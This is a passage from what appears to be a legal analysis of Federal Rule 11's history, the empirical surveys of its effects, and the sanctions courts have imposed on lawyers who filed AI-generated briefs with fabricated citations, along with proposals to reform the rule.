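The Center also sent questionnaires to all 751 active and senior federal trial judges in November 1990, and 564 completed them. Of those who gave an assessment, about 41% thought the problem of groundless litigation had improved since 1983, 43% thought it was unchanged and 8% thought it was worse. Just over half rated the rule moderately or very effective against groundless factual claims in complaints, and slightly fewer said the same for groundless legal claims. More judges rated prompt rulings on motions to dismiss very effective in controlling groundless litigation (51%) than Rule 11 sanctions (23%).

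Yet 81% of the judges said the rule had had a positive effect overall, and only 5% said it had impeded the development of the law. These opinions are weak evidence of deterrence. The judges were recalling changes over seven years, during which much else could have affected the cases they saw, and they knew only about the papers that had reached them.

### What lawyers said they did not file

Lawyers know what they decided not to file, and in the spring of 1991 Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Zemans surveyed lawyers in 11 federal districts for the American Judicature Society, a court-reform organization. They wrote to 4,496 lawyers and 3,358 answered, an unusually high response rate. Marshall and his colleagues published their main analysis in 1992. Kritzer and Zemans report results for the 2,421 lawyers who practiced in only one of the districts.

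Over the previous 12 months, 7.7% of these lawyers had worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions, but about 34% had been in a case where one lawyer raised the rule with another outside court and nothing further came of it. Almost 30% had changed what they did in a case because they were worried about sanctions, even though nobody had mentioned the rule. Mainly because of the rule, 18.3% had turned down or discouraged a case, or advised a client to settle.

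This is the best evidence from the period that Rule 11 affected lawyers' behavior, apparently well beyond the cases with sanctions. Whether the effects were good is much less clear, because the question about changing course gave examples that included extra research, leaving out a claim, and filing in state court instead. The drafters wanted extra research, but a lawyer who files the same weak claim in state court has only moved the problem to another court.

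The published 18.3% also combines different kinds of advice in a single total. Some lawyers advised a client to settle a case that would be hard to defend, which may have been sensible. Some advised against a suit they "thought had some merit", which is what critics had feared. The researchers also had no comparable answers from before 1983, so some of the caution that lawyers attributed to Rule 11 may have been ordinary prudence.

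### What the 1993 amendment changed

The civil rules committee began its review in 1990 and had the Center's findings when it proposed changes the next year. Its chairman, Judge Sam Pointer, wrote that the criticisms of Rule 11 were "frequently exaggerated or premised on faulty assumptions", but "not without some merit". The committee accepted that the rule affected plaintiffs more than defendants, sometimes caused trouble for people who had novel arguments or still needed to discover facts, and had made paying the opponent's costs the normal sanction. Most Rule 11 motions failed but still took up courts' and lawyers' time.

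Pointer's committee also objected that the rule gave lawyers who discovered a mistake after filing little reason to abandon a bad position, and perhaps a reason to keep defending it. Withdrawal would not protect them and might look like a confession. This was a different concern from O'Connor's in *Cooter & Gell*, which was about what lawyers do before filing. The safe harbor encourages lawyers to correct a paper, but it also makes filing without checking less risky.

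The final version, in force since December 1, 1993, also made sanctions discretionary. The three versions compare as follows.

| | 1938 | 1983 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer certified | Having read the pleading and believing there was good ground for it | A reasonable inquiry into fact and law | A reasonable inquiry, with a duty not to keep advocating a paper that has lost its support |
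| What the judge looked at | The signer's honesty | What a reasonable signer would have done | What a reasonable signer would have done |
| Whether a violation led to a sanction | Only if wilful, and at the judge's discretion | Always | At the judge's discretion |
| Usual sanction | None in practice | The opponent's legal fees | Whatever is enough to deter, with fines normally payable to the court |
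| Chance to withdraw the paper | None | None | 21 days after an opponent serves a motion |
| Who could pay | The lawyer | The signer, the client or both | The lawyer, the law firm or, with limits, the client |

Some of the changes made the rule stricter. The words "later advocating", on which Castel relied in *Mata*, reversed the Fifth Circuit's view in *Thomas* that the duty applied only at the time of signing. Powell and Saucer explain in *Revised Rule 11* that the amendment altered some but not all of the principles in *Thomas*. The amendment also relaxed the rule by allowing lawyers to plead facts that still need investigation. *Rule 11* also forbids a judge to impose a monetary sanction on a represented client for frivolous legal arguments, though a company like Business Guides can still have to pay for false facts.

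According to the committee note, judges would ordinarily issue a show-cause order only for conduct "akin to a contempt of court". Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether that phrase requires a judge to find bad faith. To impose a monetary sanction this way, a judge must issue the order before the parties settle or the plaintiff voluntarily drops the claims. This limits what *Cooter & Gell* allowed, although a judge can still impose nonmonetary sanctions afterwards.

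### Scalia's dissent and the surveys that followed

The Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress in April 1993. Scalia, joined on this point by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that it would make the rule toothless. He expected judges to use their new discretion to avoid punishing lawyers they knew, as people generally do when they have no duty to punish. He also argued that wronged opponents would have less reason to spend money on a sanctions motion, because compensation would now be the exception, and that the safe harbor would let lawyers file reckless papers with "nothing to lose", since they could always withdraw them. Scalia relied heavily on the Center's survey, in which four in five trial judges thought the 1983 rule was doing good, and he saw no reason to gut a rule with that much support.

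His argument about incentives was reasonable, but the survey did not measure how much of the rule's benefit came from the features the committee wanted to remove. Judges might have valued the duty to investigate and cared little whether sanctions were mandatory. The Center asked them whether to keep the rule, but it did so before the committee proposed its changes, so they could not compare the two versions.

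By mid-1995 lawyers and judges had about 18 months' experience of the new rule, and the Center surveyed samples of both. Shapard, Cort and colleagues (1995), in *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, asked how the problem of groundless litigation had changed since the amendment:

| | Judges | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger now | 9% | 1% | 10% |
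| The same | 68% | 31% | 53% |
| Smaller now | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Never a problem | 3% | 30% | 5% |
| Can't say | 6% | 27% | 20% |

If mandatory sanctions had been preventing many baseless suits, judges and defendants' lawyers should have noticed an increase once sanctions were no longer mandatory, but few did. This counts against the stronger version of Scalia's prediction, but their answers are impressions gathered soon after the change, and they might have missed a modest increase. Lawyers may also have stayed cautious because they remembered the old rule.

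The survey found some sympathy for Scalia's position on compensation. Two-thirds of the judges thought that sanctions should compensate the injured party as well as deter, but only 22% wanted a sanction for every violation, and 70% supported the safe harbor. Almost a third would have strengthened the rule even if that deterred some good claims. Plaintiffs' lawyers tended toward the opposite view, and 27% wanted to protect good claims better even if more groundless ones got through.

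Ten years later, the Center surveyed judges again, and 278 of 400 responded (Rauma and Willging 2005, *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*). Of these, 15% saw a moderate or larger problem with groundless litigation, down from 40% in 1995, though the 2005 survey covered only cases in which the plaintiff had a lawyer. Among judges appointed before 1992, who could remember the old rule, 45% said the safe harbor had reduced Rule 11 activity in their courts, and 5% said it had increased it. The committee had wanted fewer motions and seems to have got them. Lawyers may have been withdrawing bad papers, as intended, or opponents may no longer have thought a motion worth the trouble.

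### Attempts to restore mandatory sanctions

Congress departed from the committee's view for private securities suits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the judge, at the end of such a suit, to decide whether each party and lawyer complied with Rule 11. The judge must sanction anyone who did not, and if a complaint substantially violated the rule, the presumptive sanction is the opponent's legal fees for the whole case.

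A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Holds That The PSLRA Mandates Sanctions* describes one such case. A plaintiff had written in an email that the "strategy was to file these complaints to force a settlement". The trial judge found that some of the claims violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction, reasoning that the violation was not substantial because it did not concern the main claim. The Third Circuit agreed that some claims violated the rule and held that the act required a sanction. Outside securities law, the judge could have found a violation without imposing one.

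Some members of Congress wanted sanctions for violations to be mandatory in every civil case. A House bill in 1995 would have largely restored the 1983 rule, and the Center carried out its survey that year partly in response. The Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act, which the House passed in 2004, went further. It would have repealed the safe harbor, required sanctions for every violation, and made the offender pay the opponent's fees. The 1983 rule had also required a sanction, but it let judges choose whether to include fees. Under the 2004 bill, a lawyer with three violations in a district would also have lost the right to practice there for a year.

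Of the judges Rauma and Willging surveyed, 87% preferred the rule as it stood and only 4% preferred the bill. Many doubted that counting violations would be worth the trouble. Only 11% were sure they had ever encountered a lawyer with three violations in their district, and 48% said their court would need a new database to track violations.

Opponents of later bills often cited these figures. *Comments on the Proposed Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011, H.R. 966*, by the New York County Lawyers' Association, quotes the American Bar Association's objection that the case for mandatory sanctions was "not based on an empirical foundation".

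That objection is fair, but judges' approval is also fairly weak evidence for a rule. In 1990, 80% of the judges surveyed wanted to keep the 1983 rule, but by 2005 only 5% preferred it to the version that had replaced it. Experience of the safe harbor may have persuaded some judges, and many others had retired between the surveys, but we would also expect these results if judges tend to like the rule they are used to. Scalia had put too much weight on the earlier survey, and opponents of the bills risked doing the same with the later one.

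The House passed versions of the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act again in 2013, 2015 and 2017, each time without the Senate's agreement.

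## The view that the existing duty already means reading every source

Some lawyers and judges think generative models don't change the signer's duty, which is to read every authority a draft cites before filing it, no matter who or what wrote the draft. If they are right, a lawyer who copies an invented case from a chatbot breaks the same rule as one who copies a bad citation from an old brief, and courts don't need a new rule.

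The Fifth Circuit heard this argument in late 2023, after it proposed that everyone filing a brief certify either that no generative AI had helped to draft it or that a human had reviewed the generated text for accuracy. In the comments the Fifth Circuit (2024) published, Brian King of New Orleans wrote that a lazy lawyer could always paste in material from a brief found on the internet, and that nobody needed a special rule to know this was wrong. He compared court rules about AI to pet rocks and fidget spinners. Joshua Cottle of San Antonio saw no difference between a lawyer who misses the point of a case and a model that invents a case, since good lawyers double-check the cases either way.

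Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer, pointed out that invented citations are much older than chatbots. A footnote in a 1972 Supreme Court case, *Cruz v. Beto*, describes a prisoner who made up authorities such as *Aesop v. Fables* and wrote eloquent decisions for them, which other prisoners then cited. Elefant also doubted that lawyers could comply with the proposed rule, because they often can't tell which research products use generative AI. She had used Casetext to prepare her comments and could not tell whether its ordinary search used generative AI. If the court insisted on a certificate, she wanted it to cover every citation, however the lawyer had found it.

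An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and warned that it might invite satellite litigation, as critics had said of the 1983 rule. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 (King & Spalding, *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use*, 2024). In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and that "I used AI" would not excuse them.

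### The argument in *Park v. Kim*

Most of the legal reasoning behind this view comes from the Second Circuit's *Park v. Kim* (2024). Minhye Park was appealing the dismissal of her lawsuit, which a court had thrown out because she repeatedly ignored orders to hand over evidence. Her lawyer, Jae Lee, cited only two decisions in the reply brief, and the judges could not find one of them. When they ordered her to provide a copy, Lee explained that she had searched at length for a case supporting a point about injured workers' pay that she thought uncontroversial. After finding none, she asked ChatGPT for one.

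The judges reasoned from the second item in Rule 11's list, which concerns legal support for the paper's contentions. When a paper relies on court decisions for that support, the signer has to know what the decisions held to know whether they provide it. The judges concluded that lawyers must at the very least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on, and could think of no other way to make sure the support is there.

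Lee had suggested that the court warn lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The Second Circuit replied that a licensed lawyer did not need a special rule to know that her submissions must be accurate. It referred her to its Grievance Panel, which looks into lawyers' conduct, and ordered her to give Park a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary.

Lee may have been right about injured workers' pay even though the case she cited was fake. That possibility is a problem for the argument, and it is the gap that Barksdale wants to close. But Lee had made no inquiry into whether the law supported her, and the judges treated that as a failure in itself, much as Greenberg had in *Garr*. The duty to read therefore rests more on the words "reasonable inquiry" than on the requirement that the law support the contention.

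*Park* was also a disciplinary referral, not a Rule 11 sanction, but trial judges have since interpreted the rule the same way. In *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026), Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote that Rule 11 "implicitly requires" lawyers to read the cases they cite. A judge in the Southern District of New York tells lawyers in advance that they must verify all cited sources.

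### *Fletcher v. Experian*

In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit had to apply its 2024 decision to an appeal that was itself about reasonable inquiry. Robert Fletcher said that an identity thief had opened a car-finance account in his name. His lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, sued the lender, Bridgecrest, and the credit-reporting agency Experian. The trial judge decided that Jaffer had not done "even a minimal investigation" before filing, and ordered him and his firm to pay Bridgecrest about $20,000 under Rule 11 and Experian about $13,000 under section 1927.

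Heather Hersh, a colleague of Jaffer's, was the only lawyer to sign the reply brief in the appeal. The brief contained 16 fabricated quotations, many of them about the law of sanctions. One was falsely attributed to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Cooter & Gell* and said that judges must not use sanctions as "mere fee-shifting devices". In December 2025 the judges hearing the appeal listed the quotations and five other misstatements and ordered Hersh to explain whether and how she had verified them.

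Hersh answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent further questions. She then named six services, and the judges searched them for the quotations. Google Scholar does not provide summaries that could have contained the errors. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw provide summaries, but those of the cited cases did not include the false quotations. Hersh had described the other two, Casetext and vLex, as free online case repositories, but they are generative AI products.

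Hersh now admitted using AI, but only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges found that a model had written much or all of the brief and that she had not checked it. They also found that she had probably used AI to write her response to the show-cause order. They fined her $2,500 and said that a franker answer would probably have reduced the penalty. About three months before she filed the brief, a magistrate judge in Texas had found that she acted recklessly in another case and had given her only a warning.

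Before the fine, the Fifth Circuit had set aside both awards against Jaffer. It held that he needed a better opportunity to defend his investigation, and that section 1927 did not apply because the false allegations came to light early. Hersh's side had won, so its position can hardly have been frivolous, and a judge who followed *Golden Eagle* closely might have found no violation of Rule 11.

Elrod did not have to settle that question because she relied on the court's inherent power and on an appellate rule, 46(c), that lets judges discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". *Fletcher* therefore shows that filing generated text unchecked is misconduct, but it is weaker authority on what Rule 11 requires. Elrod wrote that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases, although she acknowledged in the same order that the problem was getting worse.

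### Lawyers who signed but did not draft

Many briefs name several lawyers, and usually only one has used the model. *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, concerned motions to keep certain evidence from the jury. Rudwin Ayala, who drafted them, uploaded his text to his firm's own AI tool and gave it instructions such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". Eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist.

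Neither Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor, nor Taly Goody, the local counsel who had sponsored both men's admission to the court, had seen the motions that carried their electronic signatures. Judge Kelly Rankin held that trusting an experienced colleague was not an inquiry, and compared Morgan and Goody to people who sign a contract without reading it. Even without looking up the cases, they might have noticed that the citations lacked page references and full dates. Rankin added that if they had made some inquiry, it might have been "a closer call".

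A year later the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas dealt with five signers in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent suit about cursor images on websites. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with thirty years' experience, was responding to a motion to exclude his side's technical expert while his mother and aunt were seriously ill. He asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying the motion, with supporting case law. He filed the resulting citations without checking them.

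None of the other four lawyers knew that Seth had used ChatGPT, and the lead firm banned AI tools for court filings. Judge Julie Robinson still found that all five had violated Rule 11, because none of them had checked the citations. She ordered the lead firm to adopt procedures to ensure accuracy, since a ban without training or verification would not have caught a co-counsel's mistakes. The Kansas court also treated each nonexistent quotation and misstatement of law as a violation, which goes further than *Golden Eagle*. One of the quotations stated the law accurately, but Seth had attributed it to the wrong case.

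The penalties show how judges divided the blame.

| Case | Lawyer's part in the filing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | Drafted it with the firm's AI tool | $3,000 and removal from the case |
| | Supervisor and local counsel, who never saw it | $1,000 each |
| *Lexos* | Drafted it with ChatGPT | $5,000 and loss of permission to appear |
| | Lead lawyer and senior colleague, who did not read it | $3,000 each |
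| | Local counsel, who read it but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| | Junior associate, who made small edits | Public admonishment only |
| *Gentry* | New lawyer, who drafted it with ChatGPT | $250 |
| | Supervisor, who revised other parts | $1,000 |

In *Gentry*, the supervisor paid more than the drafter because he had about thirty years' experience and had overlooked nine invented cases. The cases were listed in bullet points, which was unusual. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research, LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma held that responsibility extends to every lawyer of record. The local counsel had joined the case "as a favor" and never reviewed the filings.

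Judges agree more about who broke the rules than about who should be fined. The local counsel in *Lexos* received the drafts on the day they were due, apologized and gave up local counsel work for a year, but still had to pay $1,000. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers in another case had violated professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

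### Trusted products and borrowed research

Lawyers have also tried to blame the product. In the 2025 case *Flowz Digital*, the court did not accept a legal research product's reputation as an excuse for not checking its output. In *Mattox*, the Oklahoma court counted 14 fabricated cases and 14 other false or misquoted authorities across eleven filings. The lawyer who drafted the filings said he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and that it had changed his citations. If his account is right, he needed to check the citations after the last round of AI editing.

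In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance case, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, which worked it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, the special master the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and that at least two of the cited cases did not exist. He wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him. He ordered the firms to pay the other side about $31,000, the highest figure the Kansas court mentioned in its survey of similar cases. As in *Garr*, the second firm had adopted someone else's work without checking its sources.

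English judges reached much the same position without a rule like Rule 11. In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers' professional duties require them to check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did it themselves or took it from someone else, just as they would check a trainee's work. But she said that guidance alone had proved insufficient and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

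### Whether every citation needs the same check

Judges have long refused to reduce "reasonable under the circumstances" to a formula, and requiring every signer to read every authority looks like one. Suppose a brief has eighty citations, a third of them for legal standards that nobody disputes. Looking those up again would take hours and probably reveal nothing. In *Lebovitz*, the Seventh Circuit tied the extent of the inquiry partly to the chance that looking further would turn up something important.

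Defenders of the view can reply that *Park* sets only a minimum, as *Solomon* did when it required some affirmative conduct. The circumstances still determine how much more the signer has to do, such as how long to search for opposing decisions. But they rarely excuse failing to read a case, since decisions are public. A lawyer short of time can cite fewer cases or ask for an extension, as Robinson pointed out to Seth. And someone who read the undisputed cases for last year's brief has already done the required reading.

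I think this reply is persuasive for the lawyer who drafts the brief.

 

This view works less well for co-signers. If five lawyers must each read every case, the client may pay for the same reading five times. Greenberg saw some value in a second lawyer's reading, but Rankin's "closer call" remark suggests that a co-signer might be allowed to do less. Robinson sanctioned the Lexos lawyers partly because they collectively failed to devise a system of checking, which could mean that one reliable check would be enough. Yet she also held that no signer can delegate the duty. Neither judge had to decide whether a co-signer could ask the drafter, "Have you read all of these?" and rely on a credible yes, because no co-signer had asked the drafter that.

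Robinson answered that lawyers who had not checked the briefs did not have to sign them. The lead lawyer and his colleague could have declined to sign, since Rule 11 requires only one lawyer's signature, but the local counsel could not, because the Kansas court requires a member of its own bar to sign whatever a visiting lawyer files.

*Park* also leaves open how much of a decision the signer has to read. In *Lexos*, Seth cited page 1224 of *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* for the idea that courts may admit an expert's opinion based on a partly incorrect reading of a patent. In a footnote on that page, the court upheld the exclusion of testimony because it relied on an incorrect reading. Reading that page would have exposed the problem, but the passage that undercuts a citation can also be many pages away from the cited page.

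Gary Sasso, the president of the law firm Carlton Fields, objected that checking citations demands too little. In an email his firm sent to the Fifth Circuit, he imagined a junior lawyer confirming that every case in a ChatGPT brief exists and says what the brief claims. The brief could still miss contrary decisions or a better argument, because no person had researched the law. Defenders of the existing duty can answer that Rule 11 requires an inquiry into the law, not just the citations. But then "read every source" describes only part of the duty, and the part Sasso cared about, researching the law, is the hardest for a judge to enforce.

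### Facts, records and witnesses

*Park* concerned legal authorities, but lawyers also use models to summarize evidence, and Rule 11 covers factual contentions too. Two of the misstatements in *Fletcher* were about the case's own record. One was an invented quotation from Bridgecrest's brief. The other was a claim that "no formal Rule 11 motion was ever served", when Bridgecrest had served one at least 21 days before filing it. Elrod asked how public case databases could have caused these errors, and Hersh did not explain.

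The duty therefore covers generated statements of fact, but the method of checking may have to change. Hersh could have caught the false quotation by opening Bridgecrest's brief. To check that nobody had served a motion, she would have had to search the file, because no single document would confirm it. Checking becomes harder if a model's summary of thousands of emails includes the claim that no manager raised a concern before March. To confirm that, the lawyer might have to read all the emails, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

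Defenders would probably say that a lawyer should trace each factual statement to a page of the record, read that page, and drop or narrow any claim that can't be traced. This is sensible for most statements in a brief. For sweeping statements, the lawyer still has to decide how many documents to search or sample, which depends on the circumstances.

Courts also let lawyers rely on witnesses for facts, and witnesses use generative models. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state submitted a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration, which Hancock had drafted with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the state's lawyers had not known about the errors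 but excluded the declaration.

Provinzino wrote that a reasonable inquiry may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify the results. She did not say that lawyers must read every article an expert cites. A lawyer who asked those questions and got credible answers might satisfy her standard without opening any of the sources.

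## The view that generated claims need a stricter rule of their own

Reformers mostly agree that lawyers already have to check what they file. They complain that Rule 11 is too unclear about how much checking it requires and gives careless signers too many ways to escape penalties. Some want to amend the rule, and others want signers to promise with each filing that the authorities in it are real.

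### Why reformers think Rule 11 fits badly

In *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024), which Rodriguez summarizes, law professor Jessica Gunder objected that Rule 11 leaves out discovery papers, that its procedures make sanctions hard to impose, and that its safe harbor protects signers who withdraw their mistakes. She also expected judges to punish fictitious AI output only if the signer knew it was false or was deliberately indifferent to "obvious facts".

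The objection about discovery is the weakest, because Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry there too. The prediction about judges has mostly turned out wrong. By November 2025, Rodriguez had listed more than 40 rulings in which federal judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 over AI errors, and he found that many judges saw a violation even when the lawyer had not meant to mislead anyone. The point about procedure has held up better. In all of the first 14 cases in his main table, the judge formally raised the problem, and no opponent had already filed a sanctions motion.

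Greaves gives three reasons why the reasonable-inquiry standard fails for AI. First, the usual ways of establishing that a new technology works well enough to rely on do not apply to AI. Second, the usual ways of assigning blame do not work when people make mistakes while working with AI. Third, because a generative model is a "black box", nobody can examine afterwards how it arrived at a legal argument.

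The last two reasons have not caused courts much trouble so far. A lawyer does not need to know how ChatGPT produced *Varghese* to find out that there is no such case, and judges have blamed the signers. The first reason is harder to dismiss. Lawyers copy statutes from commercial databases without comparing them with the official printed volumes, and nobody objects, because long experience has shown that the databases are accurate. A model that its maker replaces every few months has no comparable record, so a signer who says it was reasonable to trust one has little evidence to support that claim.

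### Whether carelessness is enough

Before sanctioning a careless lawyer through a show-cause order, a judge has to decide whether carelessness is enough. Appeals courts disagree, and the answer affects most cases about fabricated authority because judges start most of these proceedings themselves.

The bad-faith requirement that bound Castel comes from the Second Circuit's *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003). The trial judge in a trademark suit found that a law firm had filed a false sworn statement from its client. He accepted that the firm's lawyers had believed their client but thought no reasonable lawyer would have. He issued his show-cause order too late for them to withdraw the statement.

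The Second Circuit reversed the sanction. It reasoned that a judge can fairly apply the objective standard to signers who have had 21 days to fix a paper, but should punish signers who had no such chance only for conduct close to contempt of court. Otherwise, lawyers might hold back evidence they honestly believed, fearing that a judge would later call the belief unreasonable. Judge Stefan Underhill dissented, pointing out that the drafters had abandoned the subjective test in 1983.

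The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, took the opposite view in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005). It held that a judge acting without a motion need only find culpable carelessness, not bad faith.

*United States v. Cohen* (2024) shows how much the Second Circuit's test protects a careless lawyer. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted a court to end his supervised release early. He looked for helpful cases with Google Bard, a chatbot he mistook for a powerful search engine, and sent what he found to the lawyer handling the request. That lawyer thought the cases came from another lawyer and cited three without looking them up, and none of the three existed. Judge Jesse Furman of the Southern District of New York considered this negligent, perhaps grossly so, but found no bad faith and imposed no sanction.

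Castel and Furman sit in the same court, and each dealt with a lawyer who had signed a filing without checking a single case. But LoDuca had also lied to get more time, while Cohen's lawyer had an innocent explanation.

Cohen's was a criminal case. If his lawyer had made the same mistake in an ordinary civil suit, the result would have depended on where he filed and who complained:

| How the mistake reaches the judge | What the judge must find | Result for Cohen's lawyer |
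|---|---|---|
| Show-cause order in New York | Bad faith | No sanction |
| Show-cause order in Boston | Culpable carelessness | Sanction likely |
| Opponent's motion, and he withdraws the cases within 21 days | Nothing, because the opponent cannot file the motion | No sanction |
| Opponent's motion, and he does not withdraw them | An unreasonable inquiry | Sanction likely |

An honest lawyer in New York who checks nothing can therefore avoid Rule 11 sanctions altogether by withdrawing the cited cases once the opponent complains. This is the best evidence for the reformers' claim that the rule has a gap, although the gap is much smaller in courts that accept carelessness as grounds for sanctions.

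The Tenth Circuit recently used a test that falls between the two. The court could not find seven of the cases that a lawyer named Amarsingh had cited in a brief, and one of her quotations did not exist either (Colorado Politics, 2026). Amarsingh admitted using ChatGPT and said she had not meant to misrepresent anything. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains that the court relied on Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, under which it asks whether the lawyer's conduct, viewed objectively, shows intentional or reckless disregard of her duties. Judge Harris Hartz found her reckless because of her "complete failure" to confirm that the cases existed and supported her points. She had to pay $1,000. Cohen's lawyer also looked up nothing, so he would probably have failed this test.

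### What Rodriguez would change

Rodriguez wants four changes, and he has drafted new text for three of them.

One proposed change would leave the rule's text as it is and have the rules committee issue guidance on what a reasonable inquiry into generated work involves. At a minimum, the signer would have to confirm that every authority exists, that it supports the proposition it is cited for, and that someone has reviewed any generated argument for "logic, clarity, and merit". The first two steps repeat what the Second Circuit said in *Park*. The third partly answers Sasso's complaint that a brief can cite real cases and still be badly argued, but it would not require anyone to look for contrary decisions.

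The guidance would also state that signers cannot delegate these duties to software or to another person, including another lawyer. Taken literally, this would prevent a co-signer from relying on the drafter's assurance that he has read the cases.

A new sentence would require judges to use the same objective standard for show-cause orders as for motions, rather than requiring bad faith. This would close the gap that let Cohen's lawyer avoid sanctions. But the sentence would apply beyond citations and AI, including to a client's sworn statement like the one in *Pennie*, where a lawyer can't always tell whether the client is lying. The Second Circuit's fear that lawyers will hold back doubtful evidence makes sense for such statements, but much less for case citations, which lawyers can look up. An amendment limited to legal authorities would deal with the AI problem without changing the standard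 for evidence like that in *Pennie*.

**The safe harbor.** If a paper contained "non-existent legal authorities", the opponent could file a sanctions motion immediately, attaching a sworn account of the efforts to find them. Withdrawing the paper would no longer end the matter, although the judge could consider the withdrawal when choosing a sanction.

Rodriguez uses two imaginary lawyers to argue for a stricter rule. Hal files a brief with invented cases. Hillary, his opponent, spends hours establishing that they don't exist and serves a motion. Hal withdraws the citations within 21 days and faces no penalty, so he does the same thing in his next brief, and Hillary has to start again. She may also have a professional duty to report him. Judges have little sympathy for opponents who keep quiet, and in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025) a Texas judge told the parties that he expected them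 to alert him to such errors.

A judge may also believe the invented cases before anyone withdraws them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer prepared an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and the trial court issued it. The wife appealed, and the lawyer's brief in the appeal contained 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. Georgia has its own court rules, but a busy federal judge could make the same mistake.

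Rodriguez overstates the 21-day wait when he compares it to a gag order. Hillary has to delay her sanctions motion, but she can tell the judge in her next brief that the cases are fake, as Avianca's lawyers did. Rodriguez acknowledges that she would give up the chance to recover her costs by doing so.

The main argument for keeping the safe harbor, which the committee accepted in 1993, is that people correct mistakes sooner when they won't be sanctioned for them. A lawyer who expects a sanction either way may be tempted to bluff, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. The proposal partly addresses this by letting judges be more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. A more practical worry is that opponents would file motions over trivial errors. A real case with the wrong volume number can look like an invented one, and if the opponent could also recover legal fees, the satellite litigation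 of the 1980s might return. The sworn statement would discourage some of these motions, because someone who had searched properly would usually have found the real case.

Others may object that losing the safe harbor would make lawyers timid. Rodriguez answers that zealous advocacy has never depended on citing fake law, which is hard to dispute as long as the exception stays narrow. But his draft leaves the exception's scope uncertain. The proposed text covers only authorities that do not exist, but in his note beneath it he extends the exception to fictitious quotations and "other false representations of law". Nearly all of the invented quotations in *Fletcher* were attributed to real cases, so they would fall under the note but probably not the text. On the broader reading, lawyers would also lose the safe harbor whenever an opponent accused them of misdescribing a precedent, a kind of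 dispute the Ninth Circuit tried to keep out of Rule 11 in *Golden Eagle*.

The case for removing the safe harbor is also weaker without the bad-faith requirement. Hillary could then use her brief to point out the fake cases, and the judge could sanction Hal for carelessness without waiting for a motion.

She would still have to pay her own legal fees, because judges can now award fees under Rule 11 only on a motion. The remaining amendment would let judges award them on their own initiative, as a few already have. In *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities v. Oakland Automation* (2025), a Michigan judge acknowledged that penalties should ordinarily go to the court but preferred to compensate the party the lawyer had harmed. In the 2005 survey of federal judges, 55% thought Rule 11 should both deter and compensate. Nelken's old objection to fee awards still applies, but the draft limits them to harm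 "directly resulting from the violation".

### What courts have already adopted

Amending a federal rule takes years, and many courts have acted without waiting. Raymond Brescia, another law professor Rodriguez discusses, thinks requirements imposed in advance, such as orders to disclose AI use, usefully complement sanctions.

Individual judges and local courts acted first. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a certificate in every filing before one of the court's judges, whether or not anyone used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If they used AI, they must certify that a human reviewed the generated language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later. The *General Court and Administration Local Rules* of California's Santa Clara County Superior Court instead make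 whoever files a document responsible for its completeness and accuracy. A lawyer who works in several courts may have to track several such rules.

On May 28, 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515, the state's rule on signatures. The court said its main purpose was to replace the differing AI orders of local courts. Signers already made three promises, and *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* added a fourth, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The court had not published the change for comment beforehand, but it accepted comments until August 11.

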